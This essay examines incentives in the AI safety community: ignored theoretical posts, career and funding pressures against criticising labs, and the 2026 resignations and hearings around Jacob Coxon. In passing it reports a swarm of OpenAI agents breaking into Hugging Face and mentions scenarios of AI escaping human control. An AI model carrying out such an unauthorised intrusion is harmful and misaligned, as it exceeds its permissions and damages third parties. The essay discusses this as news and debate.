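Of the 88 theoretical posts that readers ignore, 81 (92%) deserve it, so a busy reader would be sensible to go on ignoring them. But the other seven make up 70% of the good theoretical posts. Someone who samples the ignored posts will therefore conclude that the system works, although researchers whose good posts went unnoticed will conclude, just as accurately, that it is broken.

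A funder could measure this neglect by taking a random sample of theoretical posts that got little attention, removing the names, and paying competent people to spend a couple of weeks on each. If these readers usually agreed with the first impression, the neglect would be small. The sample has to be random because a list of ignored ideas that later turned out well will always look like neglect. The readers should include some who favor theory and some who, like Aschenbrenner, doubt it. If the two groups disagreed about the same posts after two weeks, the problem would be a dispute about standards rather than a lack of attention.

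Records of why people said no would also help, because they would show whether someone had found a fault in the work ("the second proof fails") or had been unable to judge it ("we couldn't evaluate this"). An easier test would be to check old posts by people who later joined a frontier lab. If readers suddenly start to vote for and cite a three-year-old post once its author joins, its contents can't be the reason, although the author's newer work might have led people back to it.

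### Why people are outside the labs

People who complain about the treatment of independents tend not to distinguish between researchers who never sought a lab job, those the labs rejected, and those who refused to work at a lab on principle. An observer should draw different conclusions about each group.

A researcher may never have applied to a lab because they live in a country where labs don't hire, prefer academic life, or work on something no lab would pay for. Since no lab has assessed them, their lack of a lab job is very weak evidence about their ability, and observers are mistaken to treat it as a bad sign.

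Rejection by a lab is some evidence about a researcher's ability, but an excellent theorist might fail a coding interview. Rejected researchers also have an obvious motive for saying that the field is too impressed by labs, which is a reason to check their argument rather than dismiss it.

Independent researchers who turned down a lab offer on principle have the strongest case that they are underrated. Saying that they refused may not help them much, because anyone can claim that they would never work for OpenAI. Unless they can show the offer, an observer who doesn't know them will probably give them the same credit as any other independent.

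The designer doesn't belong to any of these groups, since most of the organisations that turned her down were nonprofits. A researcher who can't get a grant or a fellowship may have a serious grievance against the field's funders and training programmes without having lost anything to someone from a lab.

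## Jobs, money and the cost of criticising the labs

People may also defer to lab staff, or avoid criticising the labs, because it is good for their careers. A LessWrong user made this argument in May 2024, when several safety researchers had just left OpenAI. The user called criticism of the labs an "under-incentivized public good", meaning that everyone benefits from it while the critic bears the cost. The argument goes roughly as follows:

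1. Many newcomers to AI safety hope to work at a lab one day, because labs offer influence, high pay and prestige.
2. They believe that a reputation for criticising a lab or its leaders would all but rule this out. (The author thought they were right.)
3. The people who criticise labs strongly are therefore mostly those who have given up on working at one.
4. Some groups that criticised the labs and wanted to warn politicians and the public got a name in core effective altruist circles for being "not serious" or "untrustworthy". The author accepted that many of the doubts about them were genuine, but suspected that people made more of these doubts when a group attacked the labs.

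The author added that the labs and Open Philanthropy controlled a very large share of the field's money, so people who didn't want a lab job had a reason to be careful too.

The author named nobody whom a lab had rejected for criticising it. The argument doesn't depend on such a case, because newcomers who wrongly believe that labs punish critics will also keep quiet. Their silence could make the critics who do speak look less capable. In an invented example, 60 of 100 newcomers want lab jobs and 40 don't, and half of each group privately have a serious criticism of a lab. If 3 of the 30 critics who want lab jobs speak up, and 12 of the 20 who don't, then 12 of the 15 public critics are people who don't want lab jobs. An observer who takes a lab job as a sign of ability may notice only that the critics don't have one, and conclude that capable people don't share their complaints.

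Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch rated the labs on their safety practices, disagreed with much of this. He replied that senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about the site, though he knew that those who disliked it might not have told him. He was also "pretty sure" that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the labs. He thought that the London company Conjecture, one of the groups with bad reputations, had mostly earned its reputation by how it behaved. But he agreed that people often don't criticise labs publicly because they fear the consequences for themselves, their organisation or their associates.

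The author answered that AI Lab Watch was a safe kind of criticism. It graded labs in about ten categories, a format effective altruists like, and did little to threaten Anthropic, the favourite lab of many senior people. Someone who rejected the labs' whole approach to safety, or wanted to take the case to politicians, would be received less warmly. But the author thought criticising labs was already less taboo than a year earlier.

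### What has happened to critics since

Until that month, OpenAI's departing staff had a more direct reason to keep quiet. In the recorded conversation *Austin vs Linch on OpenAI*, Linch said that many or most former employees had signed lifelong promises not to criticise the company, because they feared losing shares they already owned. After the terms became public, OpenAI released former employees from them.

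Several later cases count against the idea that criticising the labs ends a career. Jan Leike, who was thanked in the May 2024 argument for criticising the labs, left OpenAI and went on to work at Anthropic. Criticising one lab evidently need not ruin a person's chances at its rival, and might even improve them. While working at OpenAI, Leo Gao published a long complaint about how lab researchers form their beliefs. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

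These critics already had jobs or reputations, so a student hoping for a first interview can't learn much from them. They also mostly criticised a rival, a group of colleagues or the whole industry, which is presumably less risky than criticising the chief executive who might hire you. Nobody seems to have checked whether applicants who had publicly criticised a lab got fewer offers from it than equally good applicants who hadn't.

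People can also remain afraid to speak long after they leave a lab. In a comment under *What just happened?*, someone who had worked on communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalled that the company steered researchers away from discussing extinction and towards the benefits of AI for health and the climate, and that it took months of internal argument to relax this. The commenter also said that a vague distrust of other labs could raise people's standing inside the company, but declined to give details because "my comms training and instincts on risk-aversion run too deep even now".

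Few departing staff had criticised Anthropic before Coxon resigned in September 2026, and most public criticism had been aimed at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about, or safety researchers may have been slower to criticise the lab that more of them hoped to join.

### Ngo's retrospective

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind before OpenAI, has described this reluctance in himself. In *What just happened?* he writes that many people in the field want to influence something that feels important, and that major opportunities for influence tend to come with money, prestige and closeness to power. Such motives were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He expects that most people who joined earlier cared less about prestige than he did, but that similar motives distorted their reasoning too.

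In Ngo's account, the distortion worked through the way researchers commonly justified their jobs. When asked why they were helping to build powerful AI, they would compare the world with what would have happened if they had refused. Nobody can observe that alternative, so a clever person can nearly always describe one that favours the job they want. Other people could have challenged these stories, but he thinks they were extremely afraid of criticising anyone powerful and too quick to assume good faith.

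Ngo gives two examples from his own conduct. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to argue that faster progress was safer because it would use up a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that could otherwise allow a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the stock. He now thinks he had avoided even considering that Altman might not believe his own argument. Ngo also found that he had once strongly downvoted a LessWrong post by Adam Shimi that questioned the community's silence about the labs. He believes he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and is horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was". A strong vote from an established user can cancel out several newcomers' votes, so one lab employee's fear could make a critical post harder to find.

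Ngo's admission is good evidence about himself, since he gains little by making it, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because he says he doesn't treat other people's stated motives as authoritative and infers their real ones from arguments he finds poor. He expects the pattern to continue. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes a list from his series of mistakes he thinks the community is repeating, including trusting Anthropic too much, as it once trusted OpenAI.

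Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems whose output people can't easily check, wrote one of the best replies. He recognised himself in Ngo's account of Paul Christiano's choices at OpenAI and agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. He argued that many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any real progress on alignment will make the products easier to sell and speed up the industry. Ngo would have to weigh that against the benefits, which Marks thought might be considerable. For example, current models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and they write out much of their reasoning in words people can read.

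Ngo answered that he couldn't reliably make such a comparison and that his main complaint was about rationalisation. He wanted the community to treat hard-to-check claims about what would otherwise happen as rationalisations, unless the person making them had shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising their own employer. A commenter called Lukas objected that this rule would require too much conformity and exclude many good plans. Lukas preferred a community in which people do their best to guess what would otherwise happen, even though some will deceive themselves. I think this is a serious difficulty for Ngo, because a sincere guess and a self-serving one can read the same. Independent researchers also have to guess what would happen without their work, and their grants depend on the answer.

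Jan Kulveit, who works with a small alignment group in Prague, agreed with most of this account of the problem but doubted the proposed solution. In early 2023 the group had ideas for making language models more capable, such as letting them write out intermediate steps, and chose not to pursue or publish them. Nobody gave it credit for this, and it had trouble keeping staff and finding money, whereas a group that followed up such ideas might have grown rich and famous. Kulveit thinks most people can't keep turning down such rewards. He thinks their beliefs shift, with intelligent people only producing cleverer justifications, until the rewarding option seems harmless or even helpful, so they never knowingly choose the money over everyone's safety.

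Another commenter, apparently John Wentworth, said that he could very likely earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but would rather not die. He described training himself to notice the pull of conventional success and treat it as a trap. Kulveit thought a few dozen people he knew could reason like this in a sensible way. For everyone else, he would rather change the incentives than ask for self-sacrifice. (By 2026 his group's funding had improved.)

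### Ties between funders and labs

For someone living on grants, those incentives come mostly from funders, and some of the largest funders have close ties to the labs. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, a major AI safety donor, were both early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who long led Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and later went to work there himself. Karnofsky has disclosed the marriage often and in detail. He reported, for instance, that Amodei had made a pledge, not legally binding, to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, and that she had pledged none of her OpenAI shares.

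Anthropic's employees are becoming donors themselves. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* reported that the company was arranging for some of them to sell shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that the offer opened later that month, for up to $6 billion of shares, and that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. An Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that the company also matches donations, giving three dollars for every dollar from early employees, on up to half of their shares, and one dollar for every dollar from later employees, on up to a quarter. On these terms, an early employee with $10 million in shares who gave away half would direct $20 million to charity, including the match. If the shares lost half their value before the gift,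 the charities would get $10 million. Nonprofits that expect such gifts would therefore have a financial interest in Anthropic's success and a reason not to annoy its staff.

There is much less evidence about the effects of these ties. One LessWrong user accused Open Philanthropy of being reluctant to fund anyone who wanted to stop the AI companies, and thought friendships between its leaders and Anthropic's were a bigger problem than the investments. Oliver Habryka replied some time after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Altman in 2023. He thought grantees could safely criticise OpenAI by then, because its relations with the funder had collapsed. He thought mixed comments on Anthropic were also fine, but that it was "slightly risky" to say Anthropic was harmful and should stop.

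Habryka thought the funder did more damage through its fear of bad publicity and of anything right of centre, which he attributed to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party. He believed these fears had left MIRI, his own organisation Lightcone and many of the field's early thinkers with no chance of a grant for the work they thought most important. He warned that he was speculating about people who had reason to hide their motives, and he had lost funding himself. If he is right, a controversial independent researcher could be turned down for reasons unconnected with the labs and easily mistake this for punishment for criticising them. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had only two people making grants in technical safety, and suspected that it funded little of this work because the field outside the labs was small and offered few exciting projects. Habryka replied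 that Open Philanthropy was still by far the field's biggest funder.

A well-documented tie between a funder and a lab can support opposite interpretations. Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* criticised the grant years later, and a reader objected that Fowler had left out its purpose, which would lead bystanders to conclude that OpenAI was obviously bad and that the grantmakers were therefore bad people. A funder might have made the same grant because it wanted a say in how OpenAI behaved or because it was too fond of the company. We can't tell from the grant and the board seat which it was, or whether the funder later went easier on OpenAI's critics.

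Tallinn appears to have defended his own investment in a similar discussion. He argued that the founders would have found the money elsewhere, and that he gives away more as he gets richer, which matters most if AI advances quickly. But he accepted that the criticism was fair if an investor should choose as though deciding for everyone in the same position, and mentioned that another rationalist, Wei Dai, had turned down the chance to invest.

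So far, people can mostly only predict the effects of the new donations. One of Ngo's commenters predicted that if Anthropic gave away $5 billion in a year, the people who benefited would be those who already had status or who "wine and dine" the donors. The recipients would then have jobs to offer, and new graduates would gather around them. Researchers could check this by comparing changes in the incomes of nonprofits that criticise Anthropic with changes at similar nonprofits that don't. The donors may be more open to criticism than the commenter expects, since some of them share the critics' worries.

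### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

One such employee is Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives an unusually full account of his reasons. He had spent almost seven years at the funder, where he came to lead a team investigating how much was at stake in advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help design the character of its model, Claude. He thought the work was important and suited his training in philosophy, and he wanted to see up close what he had been writing about. He didn't mention status as an attraction.

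He raised most of the objections himself. He put the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that a wiser world wouldn't allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence given what is currently known. He still judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading lab can study the strongest models, publish its findings and set an example to the industry. He acknowledged that having so many safety researchers join Anthropic could encourage groupthink, make people less willing to speak out against the company and contribute to "bad status dynamics". He wrote that he was mostly "just biting the bullet" on these concerns.

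The case is a mildly encouraging test of the May 2024 argument. Carlsmith showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it, and he still took the job. So at least one lab will hire someone who publicly says it may help cause human extinction. He could also keep writing about AI, though he needed approval for anything specifically about his work there and planned to keep the company informed about the rest. But he was already well known, and he directed his harshest remarks at the industry as a whole. He also expected some informal pressure, and said he wouldn't feel obliged to speak up every time he disagreed with the company.

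Adam, a commenter on LessWrong, asked why Carlsmith should take shares in Anthropic if he was going to help shape Claude, since he might lose a fortune by concluding that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for ordinary reasons such as security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects.

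Another Anthropic employee said that owning shares hardly affected their judgement. They couldn't remember ever thinking about the shares when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. But they admitted to being biased "in a ton of ways", and listed their social circle, having a "stable high-status job", not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and the "inner ring dynamics" of being in the know.

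A reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is a good reason to doubt what the employee said about the shares. The admission about status is more credible because it is unflattering. It also fits Ellsberg's account of how secrets affect the people who hold them. If the admission is typical, a lab employee who gave away all their shares would remove the conflict of interest most visible to outsiders but still have several others.

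### If lab and independent salaries were equal

The effects of pay and status are hard to separate because the labs offer both. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, far more than most grants to individuals. If a donor made up the difference for every independent researcher, some of the reasons for favouring labs, or for not criticising them, would disappear, but others would hardly change.

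| Reason to favour a lab or avoid criticising it | If pay were equal |
|---|---|
| Higher income | Gone |
| Owning shares in the company | Still there, unless labs paid in cash |
| Hoping for donations from lab employees | Weaker, because nonprofits would need them less |
| The employer's name as evidence of ability | Possibly weaker, if fewer strong candidates applied |
| Access to models and inside information | Unchanged |
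| Being close to important decisions | Unchanged |
| Wanting to keep the respect of colleagues and friends | Unchanged |

With equal pay, independents would also lose a way to show that they mean what they say. Wentworth, for example, can now point to the income he gives up. This might not be a great loss. Ngo complains in *What just happened?* that effective altruists too readily take donations and other sacrifices as proof that a person can be trusted. He thinks standing up to powerful people when few others do is much stronger evidence of integrity.

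How pay became equal would also matter. Carlsmith notes that if labs paid their safety researchers much less than their other staff, some people who care about both safety and money would take capabilities jobs instead. Replacing safety researchers' shares with cash of equal value would avoid that side effect.

With equal pay, the labs would keep more of their status in some circles than in others. One of Ngo's commenters wrote that early lab employees get far more respect than people at MIRI, and that nobody offers podcasts and talks to Scott Garrabrant, a theorist the commenter rated above the lab employees they had met. Habryka was surprised and said that around him, having worked at a lab is "a pretty big hit to your reputation", especially for those who worked on capabilities, and that he would much sooner invite Garrabrant to a private retreat. A third reader thought both were right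 about their own surroundings. In this reader's view, a lab job counts against people around MIRI and Lightcone, but in the larger world of professional effective altruism lab employees "seem to be the experts and have lots of money", so they naturally have high status. Equal pay would remove the advantage in money, but lab employees would still seem to be the experts.

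## Why leaving a lab can bring more authority than never joining

Someone who leaves a lab over safety may win respect from professional effective altruists for their expertise, and from people around MIRI and Lightcone for giving up the job. Reporters and politicians take notice too. Someone who has given the same warning for years from a nonprofit or a university lacks both the company's name and a dramatic exit.

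### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and did capabilities work on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he started at OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He told the Wall Street Journal that he moved because Anthropic was known for its safety efforts. He found those efforts earnest, according to the extracts in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry agreed to slow down.

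He resigned on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that he had heard executives who sounded calm in the press admit in private that they were afraid. In his view, many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but carried on because they expected any rival to be less responsible. He was hopeful that American labs would agree to slow down, especially after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, but he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they would keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

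Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees there receive their first shares after six, so he got none, as he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still had shares in OpenAI. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

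Coxon's announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. His colleague Sam Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, pointed out that Amodei agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since he had just published an essay ruling out a halt to training.

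Critics complained that Coxon was vague. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or examples of managers ignoring a warning sign. She quoted fellow journalist Ian Krietzberg as saying that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about the practices that worried him. Coxon agreed that he had no secrets to reveal about what the industry's leaders believe.

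### Daniel Kokotajlo and Joe Benton

Daniel Kokotajlo set a precedent when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. His job there had included forecasting the future of AI. He left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result, but the company later let him keep them. He now runs the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI could escape human control. Coxon told Wired that he admired this work and might write something similar.

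Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 and introduced himself by his old job at OpenAI. He had left more than two years earlier and no longer had access to inside information about the company. His speech, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), relies mostly on public sources. He cited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and complained that OpenAI had given METR only six days on its premises. He quoted a public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. He also cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half their compute for research and development, and suggested cutting this to, say, 10%. A careful outsider could have written nearly all of the speech, but it isn't clear that the subcommittee would have invited an outsider to give it.

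Joe Benton worked on safety at Anthropic, where Hubinger managed him. He left about ten days before Coxon did, though some news stories still described him as an Anthropic researcher when he called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". He had planned to explain his departure later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to publish *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that week. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by what they were building, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. He also wrote that a company could lose control of its models without the public ever finding out, so he was joining METR to help show that outside checks are possible.

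Benton can use his inside experience more specifically than Coxon can. Someone who has done safety research at Anthropic knows roughly what to ask when METR examines the company. But he may also have to judge his friends' work, which adds to the social ties that Gyges thought made METR a weaker check.

### Knowledge, sacrifice and news value

A former insider may deserve belief because they saw things that outsiders can't see, or because they spoke against their own interest. They may also get attention because an employee turning on a famous company makes a good story, but that is no reason to believe them. All of these applied to Coxon, but they support different parts of what he said. The table covers his posts and his evidence to the New York City Council on 5 October, where he added that AI now writes most of the labs' code. Stan (2026) reported the hearing in *‘More likely than not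 that humanity loses control’*.

| Coxon's claim | What he based it on | Could an outsider have made it as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Executives are more frightened in private than they sound in the press | Things he heard them say | No |
| OpenAI's staff underrate the stakes, while Anthropic's feel trapped in a race | Working at both companies | Only second-hand |
| Staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully | Working at both companies | Only second-hand |
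| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything | Mostly public progress | Largely |
| Private companies should not start this race on their own authority | A political argument | Yes |
| A temporary ban on more capable models may be necessary | A judgement about policy | Yes |

Coxon's inside knowledge was therefore about his colleagues' beliefs and habits. This is useful because many people suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive. But once Hubinger and Marks had said much the same under their own names, people no longer had to rely on Coxon's account.

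The most memorable claim, that AI may well kill everyone, doesn't follow from people at Anthropic being afraid of it. Pretraining research prepares someone better to predict how capable the next models will be than to judge whether anyone can align them. Outsiders had also already given similar estimates. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI.

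Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, told the New York council that he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. He said he sent Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing them. An outside critic could not have supplied this account, which Google could confirm or deny.

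The size of a departing researcher's audience doesn't depend very closely on how much inside knowledge they have. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's audience with those of people who had left before him. When Jan Leike, a far more senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team had about a million in February 2026. Sharma's claim about his employer was more damaging than Coxon's. He said that his team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’*, 2026), whereas Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise. All three were insiders, so having worked at a lab can't explain why Coxon's audience was over a hundred times Sharma's.

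Coxon told Wired that the attention to his warning was "basically a question of timing". The Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Lichtenberg adds that most Americans had turned against data centres by then, and that beliefs can spread merely because people keep hearing them, true or not. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, which appeared 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo. The size of his audience is therefore no evidence that his warning was better founded than Sharma's.

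Several writers thought the most newsworthy part was that Hubinger agreed with Coxon. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, wrote that former employees had made such claims before and that the replies were more shocking. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* emphasised that a current leader of Anthropic's safety work had said this the day after a colleague quit over it. If they are right, part of Coxon's authority came from people who had stayed.

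### When quitting proves sincerity

Quitting a well-paid job is a costly signal, an act that can show what a person believes because people who don't believe it would have to give up too much. The signal works only if the gain in credibility outweighs the loss from quitting for people who are sincerely concerned, but not for those who aren't.

Suppose leaving would cost two researchers $1 million each in pay and shares (the figures are invented). One thinks the work is dangerous and would pay $600,000 to be free of it, so leaving would cost that researcher a net $400,000. The other has no such worries and would lose the full million. Whether each would gain by leaving depends on how much they value the extra credibility.

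| Value of the extra credibility | Concerned researcher | Unconcerned researcher | What quitting shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Stays | Stays | Nobody quits |
| $700,000 | Quits | Stays | Sincere concern |
| $1.2 million | Quits | Quits | Nothing |

In the last row, the rewards for quitting are so large that even someone who isn't worried at all gains by quitting. A community that greatly admires people who resign will therefore learn less from each resignation.

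Coxon's sacrifice looks real. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion, so even a junior employee's grant could have been valuable, though he hasn't said how large his was. Forlini found him vague in other respects but took the lost shares as a sign that he meant what he said. A ban on more capable models would presumably also lower the value of his OpenAI shares. However, he had a Wikipedia page within a day, and Gizmodo thought he would have more career options than the week before. He could hardly have counted on either, because Sharma's resignation seven months earlier had attracted much less attention. The next person to quit will know what happened to Coxon, so observers should be slightly more suspicious of that person's motives.

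Others may have given up less money by leaving. Axios noted that most researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after receiving their shares, so they gave up future income but kept what they had earned. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose shares he already owned, which is arguably the strongest signal of conviction among the three former insiders who testified in New York. None of this bears on whether they are right, because people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief.

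Refusing a lab's offer can cost as much as quitting. A researcher who declines gives up the same shares as one who accepts the same offer and leaves after four months, and also goes without four months' salary. As a signal, the refusal should count for at least as much. But companies don't announce that somebody turned them down, and newspapers have no resignation to report. Even when a refusal becomes public, it is hard to interpret, since the researcher might have disliked the city or the manager.

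Someone who never applied to a lab has also given something up, though less on average than someone who resigned from one. If a researcher had a one in five chance of an offer worth an extra $1 million, not applying cost them $200,000 in expectation. Some critics at nonprofits have chosen not to apply year after year, which may have cost them more in total than resigning cost Coxon.

### The perverse incentive

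This difference in visibility opens the two communities to the charge that they reward the work they fear. One researcher might spend three years making models more powerful and then quit with a warning, while another, equally able and equally worried about AI, gives the same warning from a nonprofit all along. If the first gets more respect, newcomers may conclude that they should help build dangerous AI before warning people about it.

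Coxon fits the first half of the story, but most of his reward came from X users, reporters and politicians rather than from rationalists and effective altruists. Safety organisations did welcome the attention. A headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited the resignation with propelling AI risk "into the public eye". But praise for the resignation's effect doesn't show whether people in the communities now think more highly of Coxon than of somebody who never joined a lab. Habryka's remark that capabilities work damages a reputation suggests that at least some of them don't think more highly of him.

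The incentive is also too weak to make many people join a lab just to leave it. Lichtenberg counts only about five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023, and Coxon's was the only one with such an audience. There seems to be no known case of a researcher taking a lab job with the plan of resigning publicly.

More likely, Coxon's example makes it easier to justify taking a lab job. Newcomers with doubts can now tell themselves that they will quit publicly if things go wrong and that people will listen. Such plans are hard to keep because, as Kulveit argued, beliefs shift towards whatever is rewarded. If 100 people joined capabilities teams on this basis and 10 eventually quit in protest, the public would gain 10 credible critics, but the labs would keep the other 90 as long-term employees.

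Defenders of former insiders can reply that the insiders learned something at the labs. Coxon had compared two labs from the inside, and found that even the one with earnest safety efforts felt unable to stop. An outsider could have suspected this but not observed it. This is a good defence of having been inside a lab, but a weaker one of having worked on capabilities there, because Benton learned much the same on a safety team. Inside knowledge also goes out of date, as Kokotajlo's reliance on public sources shows.

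They can also point to their influence on colleagues. Coxon addressed his last post to other lab researchers, and within a day two of his colleagues had supported him in public. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes how much power such researchers can have. The best of them are so scarce that their employers can't afford to lose them. Employees told her that they had helped to push OpenAI into backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. (A spokesperson said that what drives the company's policy is what it sees in its own technology.)

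A critic who never joined OpenAI can't threaten to quit. But nearly all of Curi's examples involve people who still had their jobs, so they are a better argument for staying than for leaving, which is what Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to do that October. Staying has limits too, as OpenAI had just fired three employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information, and Curi took this as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate.

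If these replies are right, former insiders deserve credit for what they learned and for the colleagues they persuaded. Neither reply justifies crediting them for the pretraining research itself, and a former employee who learned little and persuaded nobody deserves no more respect than a critic who never joined a lab.

### Whom politicians and reporters listened to

Some critics of the labs believe politicians take warnings more seriously from lab researchers than from outsiders. Officials reportedly tell these critics that if lab employees really thought AI might kill everyone, they would be asking governments to shut down the whole industry, including their own employer. The critics therefore think a dozen respected lab researchers who called for a shutdown could achieve more than another outside expert. Sceptics answer that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to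 speak freely, has already given such warnings, and that a handful of less famous employees would be unlikely to do better.

Events in September 2026 partly support the critics. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after the posts by Coxon and his colleagues. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed treated the resignation itself as evidence, observing that most "tech geeks" don't quit because their technology could end humanity. No outside critic seems to have had that effect in two days. Curi thought some lab researchers had become nearly as influential in this debate as Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman.

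But the politicians who went furthest were already persuaded. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had said the week before that they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, with only four days left in session before the election.

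The invitations that followed went to a more mixed group than the headlines suggested. According to a reader who watched Kokotajlo's Senate hearing, the other witnesses were the law professor Paul Ohm and METR's Chris Painter. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) gives the guest list for Sanders's briefing.

| Event in 2026 | Experts | Former lab researchers among them |
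|---|---|---|
| Briefing for senators, 16 September | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra | Hinton |
| Senate subcommittee, 30 September | Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Ohm, Chris Painter | Kokotajlo |
| New York City Council, 5 October | Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo, Alex Turner | All three |

Former lab researchers had five of the nine places, a large share for a small group. But three of the five were at one hearing, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had been urging AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Someone who has never worked at a lab can't be a whistleblower about it, so the council had a particular reason to want former researchers. It had to subpoena Kokotajlo and Turner, so their appearance shows that the council wanted their evidence, but not that they were eager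 to give it.

Sanders did invite Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has argued for greater caution from outside the labs for years. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. But Tegmark was already famous, and none of the nine came from MIRI, which has been making the argument about extinction for longer than almost anyone.

Reporters were more one-sided. Within days of resigning, Coxon had given interviews to the Wall Street Journal, Axios, Time and Wired. Gizmodo was surprised by the reaction to what it considered old news. It noted that Coxon's attitude and tone resembled those of a new book on the same subject by Robert Wright, a journalist who was not resigning from a lab.

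Cotra's invitation is the most useful one for comparing insiders with outsiders. The senators' briefing was largely about the Hugging Face attack, which she had investigated from outside OpenAI. The investigation gave her first-hand knowledge of the attack, though she had never helped build the models involved.

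## Whether the communities should reward people differently

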